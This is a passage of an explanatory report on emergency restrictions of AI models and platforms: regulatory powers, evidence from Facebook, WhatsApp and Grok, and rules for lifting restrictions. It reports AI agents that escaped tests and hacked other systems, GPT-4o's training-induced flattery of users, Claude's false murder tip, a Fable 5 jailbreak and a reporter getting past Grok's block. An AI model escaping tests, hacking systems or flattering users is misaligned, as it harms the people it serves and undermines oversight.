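Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents and test a model itself. If a test gives it serious and well-supported concerns about a risk to the EU as a whole, it can tell the company to reduce the risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn from the EU market or recalled. Under the Act, the Commission may "request" these measures, but a company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its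 worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission normally gives the company at least ten working days to respond before imposing a measure. In an urgent case, it can act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, over AI agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other systems.

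Italy's order against ChatGPT shows how fast an ordinary regulator can move. The president of the data protection authority signed it alone on 30 March 2023, under an emergency rule that made the order lapse unless the other members ratified it within 30 days. OpenAI could challenge the order in court. On 11 April the authority published a list of what OpenAI had to do, and ChatGPT was back on 28 April. The authority also published its reasons for the order, including the lack of any check on users' ages, so people could debate whether the privacy problems justified blocking a whole country.

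US export controls allow the same speed with far fewer protections. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule first. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts these decisions from most of the law that normally lets the public comment on new rules and courts review whether an agency acted reasonably. A company can still argue that the government violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but it would have a much harder time winning on the grounds that the decision was unreasonable. The government itself ended the restriction on Fable 5, and it can still use the same power.

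### Requests that are hard to refuse

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later than the December deadline. Auditors could check whether a company's staff really have the authority to stop something. But the commitments are voluntary, so they do not give officials a new power to order a restriction.

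The National Security Agency (NSA), the US intelligence agency responsible for breaking codes, made a much less public request. In 2026, while testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects data on the internet. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were progressing much faster than expected. They had not broken the main forms of encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked the companies to pause, partly for fear that China could steal the work.

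The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that, according to Reuters' sources, all three companies had done so at the NSA's request. One source said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

Companies reportedly imposed this restriction outside their normal plans because of a danger they could not yet measure. It was not a misuse incident, though, because nobody is known to have used the findings to attack anyone.

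In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI responded that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They also defended testing models for the ability to find such weaknesses, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to replace the encryption. They announced limits on access to the research and on customers' ability to find weaknesses in widely used encryption, but they did not announce a pause.

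The statement and the press reports can both be true. A company can pause new research and still defend its value, and it may have promised officials not to discuss the pause. But outsiders have to rely on unnamed sources to learn what three leading AI companies have stopped doing and why.

The NSA is considering further measures, according to the same Reuters report, including security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work and a first look for the agency at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. The obvious objection, in the headline of Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, is that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over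 math". A pause by three American companies does not stop a laboratory elsewhere from finding the same weaknesses, although it could allow more time to replace the encryption.

In principle, a company can refuse a request. According to the White House adviser David Sacks, Anthropic refused a request in June to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and the export order arrived the same day. Any AI company that gets a call from the NSA now knows this, so an informal request may work much like an order, except that there is no document to publish and nothing to appeal. VandeHei also writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models out of public view, "like a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks the cooperation over encryption looks like "smart, proactive thinking".

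### What must companies report?

California's SB 53 gives large AI developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours.

These laws mainly cover catastrophic harm. Claude's false murder tip, for example, probably would not count as a critical safety incident in California. A deadline also does little when the company has not noticed the incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it made the connection, so even a 24-hour deadline starting at discovery would have changed little.

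Incident reporting is useful because officials can compare incidents at different companies, which no company can do alone. But an official who reads a report and thinks a model should be taken offline needs a separate legal power to order it, or has to ask the company to do it.

### Speed and due process

The case for letting governments act fast is that companies have the wrong incentives and sometimes too little information. X, for example, blocked Grok's undressing edits for everyone only after regulators had begun to investigate. Officials may also have intelligence that a company lacks, such as evidence that a foreign group is already exploiting a flaw. If a jailbreak really could help someone start a pandemic, officials should not have to wait through ten working days of legal argument before acting.

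The case for due process is that governments make mistakes too, and their mistakes can affect everyone at once. The Fable order shut out Americans it was not aimed at, and a short discussion beforehand might have produced a narrower restriction. Because the letter included no reasons, independent experts could not check the government's reasoning, and customers could not tell whether they were losing the model because of a serious danger or a political quarrel.

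Appeals are important but slow. Fable was available again after about 18 days, sooner than most courts would decide a complicated technical case. A ruling could still discourage careless orders in future, but users need some protection during the emergency. Publishing the reasons for an order serves this purpose better than an appeal, because experts can start testing those reasons the same day.

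Officials sometimes have a good reason to keep part of the evidence secret. The NSA, for example, would help attackers by explaining exactly which weaknesses worried it. That reason does not justify hiding that a pause exists, how long it is meant to last or which agency asked for it. Judges or outside experts with security clearances could examine the secret evidence.

The EU's rule for urgent cases is probably the best model. Officials can act first, but must give their reasons and hear the company promptly afterwards. Under this rule, a government could still have taken Fable 5 offline on the evening of 12 June, but it would have had to explain within days why a jailbreak that Anthropic called minor was dangerous enough to justify a worldwide withdrawal.

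## Do emergency restrictions reduce harm, and what do they cost?

Most of the published evidence on whether emergency restrictions work measures exposure, meaning how many people saw a piece of content, because platforms count views automatically. Harm is much harder to measure, and a fall in exposure does not always reduce harm by the same amount.

| Misuse | What an operator can count | The harm | Would halving the count halve the harm? |
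|---|---|---|---|
| Scam posts from hacked accounts | Views | Money that victims lose | Roughly, since any viewer might pay |
| Fake sexual images | Images made and viewed | Distress and humiliation of the person pictured | Only partly, since one picture can be enough |
| False claims of election fraud | Views and shares | Violence, lost trust in elections | Unclear, since very few viewers ever act |
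| Hacking with an AI model | Requests blocked | Break-ins | Only if the attackers have no other tool |

### Facebook's measures of 2020

Two groups of researchers have looked for the effects of the 63 temporary measures that Facebook prepared for the 2020 US election. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used data from Meta on how often people viewed links to more than a thousand news outlets. The share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in relative terms (for example, from 10% to 7.6%) in the period from election day, 3 November, to 8 March 2021.

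The dates don't fit any single measure well. Bagchi and colleagues treat the whole period as one, although Facebook's extra weight for reliable news was off for about five weeks of it. Other measures may have kept the share down, or people may have read more mainstream news after the election. Bagchi and colleagues also mention a possible surge in election misinformation, which could have affected their estimate.

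From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen Facebook users a feed with the newest posts first and compared them with users who kept the ordinary feed. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% smaller in the ordinary feed. But Facebook was using emergency measures to reduce misinformation in that feed at the time, so the difference may not show how well its usual ranking protects people.

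The period that Bagchi and colleagues identified covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the emergency measures cut the ordinary feed's untrustworthy share by 24% on those days and did not affect the newest-first feed, the gap between the two feeds would have been roughly 32% without the measures, instead of 41%. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, so the exact figure means little, but the ordinary feed would probably still have had a smaller share of untrustworthy content.

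Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but they did not report the emergency changes. Guess and several of those colleagues later worked on *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), which focuses on those changes. Its academic authors asked Meta for more details of the measures but did not get them.

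González-Bailón and colleagues traced about 1.02 billion posts that American adults published and others reshared between July 2020 and the end of January 2021. For privacy reasons, they had detailed data only on the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 reshares. They counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers had rated it or matching content false. They used public reports to divide the seven months into periods of ordinary and intense moderation. The table gives the average number of reshares for the posts with at least 100.

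| Period | Moderation | Misinformation | Political posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July to 8 October | Ordinary | 770 | 735 | 951 |
| 9 October to 10 December | Intense | 495 | 674 | 928 |
| 11 to 31 December | Ordinary | 572 | 583 | 885 |
| January | Intense | 534 | 645 | 798 |

When the first intense period began, the average for misinformation fell by 36%, compared with 8% for political posts and 2% for all posts. A general loss of interest in Facebook can't explain that difference. The number of widely shared misinformation posts fell by about 90% between July and the start of December, and their daily views dropped from about 50 million to almost none just before the election.

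But much of that decline came before 9 October, so the emergency measures can't explain all of it. González-Bailón and colleagues think that Facebook was tightening its moderation throughout, since interest in politics was not falling in the months before a presidential election. This is plausible, but they had no complete record of what Facebook changed.

The rebound in December 2020 is better evidence. As Facebook lifted its measures, the number of widely shared misinformation posts rose about tenfold, at a time of year when people normally lose interest in elections. But Trump was still disputing the result and the Stop the Steal campaign was growing, so there was also more misinformation to share.

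Views of misinformation jumped the day after the election, during a period of intense moderation. González-Bailón and colleagues suggest that either the measures were a poor match for what people were posting or moderators could not keep up. Facebook's log supports the first explanation, because the company did not begin down-ranking claims of voter fraud until 5 November.

Neither study can isolate the effect of a single measure. Facebook switched on three of its main measures between 5 and 7 November, while votes were still being counted and false stories about the count were spreading. If misinformation then fell, the cause could have been any one of the measures, all three together, or the end of the count. To separate the measures' effects, Facebook would have had to apply different measures to different users.

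The closest thing to a test of a single measure is an analysis of the change in news ranking, based on the desktop browsing of 1.3 million Americans. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. Daily visits to low-quality publishers fell after the change, but it had little effect on those publishers' traffic from month to month. This doesn't contradict the finding of Bagchi and colleagues, because people can see a headline on Facebook without visiting the website, and many use Facebook on their phones.

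### Does seeing less misinformation change what people do?

An experiment during the same election tested whether lower exposure to untrustworthy sources changed what people thought. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) studied nearly 16,000 volunteers. For half of them, the researchers removed posts from sources that had repeatedly published misinformation, which cut exposure to those sources in their feeds by about 70% over three months. This had no measurable effect on any of ten outcomes on either platform, including belief in false claims, political polarisation and trust in the media.

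The change in what most people saw was small. According to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), average daily views of posts from these sources fell by about 54% on Facebook, from 5.6 to 2.6. They presumably didn't fall further because people also came across some of these posts outside the main feed. Such posts made up only 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, while 23% of users accounted for about 80% of exposure. The study found no effect among heavy users either, although those estimates are less precise.

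In *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), the university's Marian-Andrei Rizoiu calls the experiment good science but lists several reservations. Facebook's emergency measures were already reducing untrustworthy content in the comparison group's feeds, so the experiment tested the effect of reducing it further. It also counted only sources that fact-checkers had flagged at least twice. Rizoiu cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of flagged ones. Twelve of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees, though the lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text.

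Even so, the result fits other evidence. Guess and colleagues' newest-first feed contained more untrustworthy content, but CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* notes that it did not change users' political knowledge or attitudes over three months. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) tracked the online activity of two large groups of Americans, one during the 2020 election and one during the pandemic. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram did not significantly reduce their ability to tell true claims from false ones. A few weeks of down-ranking will therefore probably not change many people's minds.

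But most emergency interventions are meant to stop people from doing something, and an experiment on attitudes provides little evidence of whether they do. Violence is so rare that an experiment of this size would almost certainly miss it. Suppose, using invented numbers, false claims lead one user in 100,000 to join a riot and a restriction halves that risk. With 8,000 people in each group, researchers would expect 0.08 rioters without the restriction and 0.04 with it, so they would probably see none. Across Facebook's 231 million adult US accounts, the same restriction would mean about 1,150 fewer rioters.

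Rioters also have to find each other, and the experiment could not test whether a site-wide measure stops a group from forming, because it cleaned up some people's feeds but not their friends'. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more generally that randomised trials work well for outcomes that each person has independently, but badly for those that emerge from a whole society, such as polarisation.

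People who write posts may also react to a restriction. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that they learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what everyone can read. A test on 8,000 readers gives writers no reason to change what they post. A site-wide restriction might, though probably not if everyone expects it to end in a few weeks.

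A bitcoin scam can work without changing anyone's political beliefs, and people who never see it cannot fall for it, so the null result on attitudes is no reason to doubt that Twitter's freeze in July 2020 saved people money. Nobody knows how much, because that depends on what the attackers would have posted next.

### Forwarding limits on WhatsApp

WhatsApp said that frequently forwarded messages fell by 70% within about two weeks of its introducing a one-chat forwarding limit in April 2020 (The Next Web, *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in 'viral message' forwards after applying limits*, 2020).

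Some of the 70% drop follows directly from the limit, because a user who previously forwarded a message to five chats and now picks one sends 80% fewer copies, regardless of its content. The pandemic surge in forwarding might also have subsided anyway. The figure is good evidence that the limit reduced mass forwarding, but because it covers harmless messages as well as rumours, it can't show whether harmful messages fell by more or less than 70%.

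*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* used simulations to test how forwarding limits affect the spread of a rumour. The researchers joined thousands of public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and mapped which groups shared members. They then simulated a message spreading through this network. Each person who received it had some chance of forwarding it to at most five, 20 or 256 groups, depending on the limit being tested.

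Limiting forwards to five chats delayed a highly viral message but did not stop it. The researchers put the delay at about tenfold in one part of the paper and up to a hundredfold in another, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They did not test the later one-chat limit, and they could not see private groups, where most conversations take place.

The basic simulation also assumes that people never lose interest in a message. In the real groups, about 80% of images disappeared within two days. When the researchers gave the simulated message a limited life, one that lasted 100 steps still reached more than half of users with a limit of five. But if people lose interest sooner, the message has less time to spread, and slowing it can permanently reduce the number of people who see it. A limit may therefore work rather well against a rumour that people will stop believing by morning, but poorly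 against a false claim that stays interesting for months.

More recent evidence comes from real messages sent while the limits were in force. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) studies 5.2 million messages from almost 6,000 groups. About 3,500 people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh agreed to share the messages. The paper estimates that those containing misinformation, hate speech or propaganda reached about five times as many people as normal messages.

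That comparison is somewhat unfair, because Liu and colleagues looked for harmful messages only among those already forwarded many times. The harmful messages reached nearly twice as many people as harmless messages that were also forwarded many times. Harmful messages still spread well under the limits. They might have spread much further without the limits, but the team had no data from before 2018 for comparison.

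If one limit is not enough, an operator can combine several weak measures. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, modelled a deliberately modest package:

- After two hours, the platform slows 5% of content, making it 10% less viral.
- After four hours, it removes a fifth of the content it has slowed, or 1% of the total.
- A prompt to think before sharing reduces individual sharing of misinformation by 10%.
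- Accounts that the platform has already removed stay banned, and verified or very popular accounts lose access after three strikes.

Each of these measures works best at a strength that no platform could realistically use, such as removing nearly all misinformation. Bak-Coleman and colleagues concluded that combining even modest versions of them could substantially reduce its spread. One reason is that small reductions compound. If every step in a chain of shares produces 10% fewer new shares, the tenth step is about 35% as large as it would otherwise have been. This conclusion comes from a model, however, and real users may change their behaviour in response to the measures.

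### Did the restrictions on Grok work?

By one estimate, Grok's account was posting about 6,700 sexualised images an hour before X restricted anything. To tell whether the restrictions reduced that rate, we would need counts made in the same way after X limited public requests to subscribers, and again after it announced its wider block.

Even then, counting public posts could overstate the reduction. Suppose the first restriction ended all such posts, but half of the users who had been making them switched to Grok's separate app and continued at the same rate. The public count would fall from 6,700 an hour to zero, while people would still be making 3,350 an hour. (The switching rate is invented.) Only xAI had the records to count images across every way of using Grok.

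In The Verge's UK tests, a reporter got past the wider block after a few attempts. This is good evidence that the block was incomplete, but it doesn't show how many other people tried or how many gave up.

The restrictions may also have reduced harm without reducing the number of images much. A picture posted under a woman's own photo, where her friends and colleagues can see it, usually does more damage than one a stranger makes and keeps private. Moving image generation out of public replies would therefore help, although a private picture can become public later.

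### What restrictions cost

The simplest drawback is that people lose access to useful information. In another experiment during the 2020 election, researchers removed reshared posts from people's feeds, which went further than Facebook's emergency measure of slowing some reshares. The change did not reduce polarisation. It did reduce political knowledge, according to a passage from the research's introduction included in Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023). People apparently learn some of their news from posts that friends reshare.

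Down-ranking a whole subject can do much more damage. Talaga and colleagues studied 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations and found that reactions to them fell by an average of 78% between 2021 and 2024, as Meta showed people less news. The outlets were still posting, and reactions to pages about subjects such as sport and shopping rose. Low-quality outlets lost the most, but good ones suffered too. This was a long-term policy, not an emergency intervention, so it shows what can happen if a company leaves a broad restriction in place for years.

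By contrast, the restriction that Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues tested removed only about three of the 250 posts a typical user saw each day. Even a small benefit could justify so little inconvenience to readers, though the affected publishers might disagree. But a measure this narrow requires a list of bad sources. Meta stopped using independent fact-checkers in the United States in 2025, so it no longer has the system that produced such a list.

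Restrictions also push misuse elsewhere, sometimes within the same service. In 2020 Facebook reduced the reach of pages and groups that repeatedly shared misinformation, but did not apply the same penalty to ordinary users. González-Bailón and colleagues found that ordinary users had started 89% of the widely shared misinformation posts, and they think the gap in enforcement is the simplest explanation. Facebook extended the penalty to users in 2021.

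People can also respond to restrictions by moving to another platform. The researchers could see only Facebook, so they would have counted someone who took their false claims elsewhere as a success. AI companies have the same problem. A company can see from its logs that it blocked a request, but not whether the person then made the same request to an open-weight model. If they did, the company has lost a customer without preventing any harm.

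Harmless users have fewer ways to make their losses visible. AI companies publish the share of harmless requests that their classifiers block, but a mistaken block may delay a student by a minute or a hospital's security team by an hour during a break-in. A fair estimate would weight each block by what it interrupted. The 18-day withdrawal of Fable 5 calls for the same weighting, because it was a nuisance for most customers but a serious loss for some cyber defenders.

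### How could operators find out more?

Operators could learn a lot by keeping a public record of their changes. Bagchi and colleagues point out that researchers commonly register experiments in advance, but platforms do not register major changes to their algorithms. If Facebook had published the date and purpose of each measure soon after the election, outside researchers could have checked the measures' effects against their own data. Facebook could have delayed publication until the details were of little use to attackers.

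A better design is staggered activation, in which the operator switches on a restriction in different places at different times, in random order. Suppose two similar regions each have 1,000 harmful posts an hour. The operator restricts one, where the number falls to 600, and has not yet restricted the other, where it falls to 900. The restriction therefore reduced harmful posts by about a third, from the 900 expected without it to 600. A before-and-after comparison of the first region alone would overstate the reduction at 40%, because it would include the fall that would have happened anyway. With several restrictions, the operator could switch them on in a different order in each region to learn which one worked.

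Tests of emergency restrictions work better when they compare whole regions or networks rather than individual users. If WhatsApp limited forwarding for only half the users in a network, the other half would keep sending them rumours, and the measured effect would be smaller than the effect of limiting everyone.

The alternative is a holdout group, a small random share of users whom the operator leaves unrestricted. Facebook's size would make this a powerful test, because one per cent of its adult US accounts is 2.3 million. At the invented rates used above, researchers would expect about 23 rioters in the holdout group and 12 in an equally large restricted group. They might be able to detect that difference if they could find out who had rioted.

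In that example, the operator would let about 11 more people join a riot for the sake of a measurement, and the people they hurt would never have agreed to take part. A holdout group would have been worse with Grok, because the operator would have had to let a random set of users go on using it to undress women in photos, and those users would have borne none of the risk.

The objection to holdout groups is weaker when nobody knows whether a restriction helps. People in the holdout group then miss any benefits but also avoid any drawbacks. Applying an untested restriction to everyone is also an experiment, but the operator learns less from it because there is no comparison group. This might justify a holdout when an operator slightly lowers the ranking of doubtful posts, but not when it removes copies of a livestreamed murder, because it already knows that removing a copy prevents someone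 from seeing it.

Operators can avoid much of the problem by experimenting when they lift a restriction. Once they think it is safe to remove, they can remove it in randomly chosen regions first and restore it if abuse returns. False positives are even easier to study. A company can have people review a random sample of the requests its classifier blocked, which takes some staff time but leaves nobody unprotected.

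## When should an emergency restriction be lifted?

An operator that wants to lift a restriction one region at a time still has to decide when it is safe to begin. Starting too early lets the abuse return, while waiting too long restricts harmless users after the danger has passed. Meta has published a short rule for this decision, and stock exchanges have much more detailed rules for restarting trading after a sharp fall.

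A version rollback is a different decision from lifting a restriction, because the operator also has to know whether the older version is safe.

### A version rollback: GPT-4o, April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered people excessively. The fault came from training rather than misuse. During this training, a model writes answers, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the new score, together with other changes, weakened the effect of an existing score that had limited flattery.

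Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, reported that before OpenAI released the update, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version felt off and had started a discussion channel about its flattery. But in a trial with a small share of users, people liked it and were more likely to come back each day, so OpenAI released it. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

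The update reached all users on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw it. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This was quick but could only reduce the model's flattery. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, said in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) that once training has made a model flatter people, no setting can simply turn the behaviour off. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable for its 500 million weekly users.

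The previous version, from late March, was also too flattering. Sam Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. ChatGPT therefore remained too flattering, though less so, until August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nobody can attribute these to one version, but they make OpenAI's choice harder to defend. OpenAI should at least have tested the March version for excessive flattery, but it had no test ready.

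OpenAI then promised to add tests for flattery and to block a release over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, give more weight to its hands-on testers, and publish known limitations with each update. The promise to block releases is the most useful, since it would probably have stopped the April update.

### Meta's rule for temporary measures

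Meta turns off a temporary measure once the signals it is tracking "return to normal levels" and it has decided that the risk to safety, on or off its platforms, has subsided. The company describes this rule in *How We Adapt Our Systems In Response To Heightened Risk*, last updated in December 2022. Requiring both conditions is sensible because Facebook's metrics were back to normal when it lifted measures in the month before the Capitol attack.

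Meta mentions a few signals, such as the amount of rule-breaking content and the appearance of new kinds of abuse, but it gives no thresholds and doesn't say how long a signal must stay normal. A count taken over one quiet night could therefore satisfy the rule.

A signal may also be normal only because the measure is working. Suppose that 100 harmful posts an hour normally get through, that a crisis raises this to 400, and that an emergency filter stops 75% of them. The operator now counts 100 an hour, exactly the normal level. If it lifts the filter, the count goes back to 400. (These numbers are invented.)

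To correct for this, the operator can divide the count by the share of posts that still get through, which gives 100 ÷ 0.25 = 400. It should keep this filter in place until the count falls to 25 an hour. In general, the count has to fall to N × (1 − e), where N is the normal level and e is the share of posts that the measure stops.

Operators rarely know e. They can often count attempts more easily, including those the filter stops. GIFCT did something similar after the Buffalo attack, when it considered how many new copies of the video people were still trying to upload. But attempt counts can mislead too, because people who keep failing may give up until they hear that the filter has gone. The operator may eventually have to lift the restriction for a few users and see what happens.

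After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta faced a surge of graphic posts, so it let its software remove posts from Israel and Gaza on weaker evidence than usual. Meta intended the change to be temporary but still had not reversed it by 11 December, about nine weeks after the attack, according to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision.

The case concerned an Instagram video from November that showed injured and apparently dead people, including children, after a strike at or near the hospital. Meta's software removed the video and rejected the user's appeal, and Meta restored it only after the Board chose the case. The looser setting may not have caused this removal, because the software was highly confident that the video broke the rules. But the Board's wider criticism is persuasive. It accepted that the first response to a crisis can require exceptional measures, but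 by November the problem was no longer terrorists broadcasting their own atrocities. Few journalists could reach Gaza, and people there were using such videos to show what was happening to civilians.

Meta's own rule would have allowed it to keep the measure, since a war was still going on and the risk to safety had not subsided. A better rule would require Meta to check whether the problem that prompted each measure still exists.

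This is difficult if nobody wrote the reason down. In a related case, the Board could not tell whether another of Meta's temporary changes was part of its crisis protocol or improvised by staff, according to JURIST's *Oversight Board reverses Meta removal of two social media posts* (2023).

### What stock exchanges do

A fixed end date would have forced Meta to decide again. Stock exchanges use very short time limits. When share prices fall sharply, a market-wide circuit breaker stops all trading for a set time so that people can take in the news. The table gives the American rules from NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) and the South Korean rules from Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). Both countries measure the fall in a share index from the previous day's close.

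| Level | US trigger | US halt | South Korean trigger | South Korean halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | At least 15 minutes | 8% | 20 minutes, then a 10-minute auction |
| 2 | 13% | At least 15 minutes | 15% | 20 minutes, then a 10-minute auction |
| 3 | 20% | Rest of the day | 20% | Rest of the day |

The end of the US halt is the earliest time at which trading can resume. To reopen each share, the exchange collects buy and sell orders and looks for one price at which to trade them. On two of the NYSE group's exchanges, this price must fall within set limits. If it does not, the exchange widens the limits and tries again five minutes later.

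The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) describes how these rules were corrected over decades. The first version, in 1988, stopped trading for an hour if the Dow Jones index fell by 250 points, then about 12%. By 1996 share prices had risen, and 250 points was only about 4.5%. Exchanges raised the trigger to 350 points, but the only halts under the point-based rules came in October 1997, when 350 points was again about 4.5%. The exchanges then switched to percentages. An AI company that sets its threshold at 500 flagged requests a day will have the same problem as its service grows, so it should use a percentage of all requests instead.

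The current American triggers date from 2012, and the market first reached them in March 2020, when the pandemic caused four halts in ten days. The mechanics worked well, and all the shares in the S&P 500, the index that sets off the halts, reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. It is less clear whether the halts calmed traders. The exchanges thought they did, because prices became steadier afterwards, but the SEC found the evidence inconclusive. Three of the halts came at the start of the day, when prices usually swing most, so prices would probably have settled down anyway.

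### Do people rush to act before a halt?

Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell while they still can, which would push prices down and bring the halt on sooner. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model that attributes the effect to investors' fear of being stuck with shares they cannot sell. They also examined trading from 2013 to 2020 in S&P 500 futures, contracts whose value follows that index. As the market approached the trigger for a halt, price swings grew at an accelerating rate and trading increased, as the model predicted.

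China seems to have had a severe form of this problem. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that the country introduced a circuit breaker with a 5% trigger in January 2016. The breaker stopped trading on two of its first four days, and China quickly abolished it.

Other evidence suggests that trigger levels do not pull prices towards them. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), an industry group, studied the American halts of March 2020 and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before them. The exchanges noted in their own study that the index kept falling after all four halts but never reached the second trigger, set at 13%, even on 16 March, when it was down 12.18%.

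Neither side has settled the question. Exchanges have an interest in defending their rules, and four halts are a small sample. Chen and colleagues' data also have a weakness, because a market nears a trigger only when something alarming is happening, and trading would be frantic then even without a circuit breaker. The effect is probably real where the trigger is tight compared with ordinary price swings, as it was in China.

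An operator has more reason than an exchange to worry about users knowing its thresholds, since some of its users are deliberately trying to do harm. If those users know that a limit starts at a certain number of reports and ends after three quiet days, they can send as much as possible before it starts, then stay quiet for three days to get it lifted. Operators should therefore publish when they will review a restriction and what kinds of evidence they will use, but keep the exact thresholds private.

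### How sure should an operator be?

Exchanges can reopen after 15 minutes because they can halt trading again if prices keep falling. South Korea's exchange halted trading on consecutive days in July 2026. The second halt was its eighth that year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

The same reasoning applies to an AI feature. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a restriction costs $480,000 a day and lifting it today carries a 30% chance that the abuse returns and does $50,000 of damage an hour. If staff can restore the restriction within an hour, the expected damage from lifting it is $15,000, so the operator has little reason to wait. If they would need two days, the expected damage is $720,000, and waiting another day is worthwhile if it would cut the chance of a return to below 10%. A company that keeps its switches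 working after an incident can therefore lift restrictions sooner. This doesn't hold for harms that nobody can reverse, such as the release of a pathogen.

An operator also needs to avoid turning a restriction on and off every day. If it imposes a limit at 200 harmful requests per 100,000 and lifts it below 200, a rate that varies between 190 and 210 will repeatedly trigger and lift the limit, which customers will find worse than a steady restriction. The usual remedy is to set a lower threshold for lifting, such as 50. US exchanges instead allow each circuit-breaker level to halt trading only once a day. The South Korean exchange also ignores brief dips by requiring the index to stay below the trigger for more than a minute before trading halts.

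### Lifting part of a restriction

Sometimes the danger will not go away, and the operator can only make the restriction more precise. Fable 5's original biology safeguards sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. They were a precaution at launch, not a response to an incident, but Anthropic later had to loosen them in the same way as an emergency restriction. The alternative had been to delay the whole model's release for weeks or months while the company built a more precise classifier.

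Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version still caught dangerous requests. On 7 August it announced that biology questions went to the weaker model about 85% less often in its tests.

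People can now ask Fable about their lab results or symptoms, and doctors get more help with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional researchers have gained little. Anthropic wants to give them access through programmes that check who they are.

The 85% figure includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, so it isn't a false positive rate. Most of the questions no longer blocked were presumably harmless, because very few people ask a chatbot about biological weapons. But Anthropic published no matching figure for dangerous requests, writing only that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on them. Outsiders need both numbers to judge whether loosening the restriction was safe.

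Even so, this was a good way to loosen the restriction. Anthropic still thought Fable could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so under a rule like Meta's, which keeps a restriction in place until the risk subsides, a student with a question about cells would have had to wait indefinitely.

### Outside testing and permanent measures

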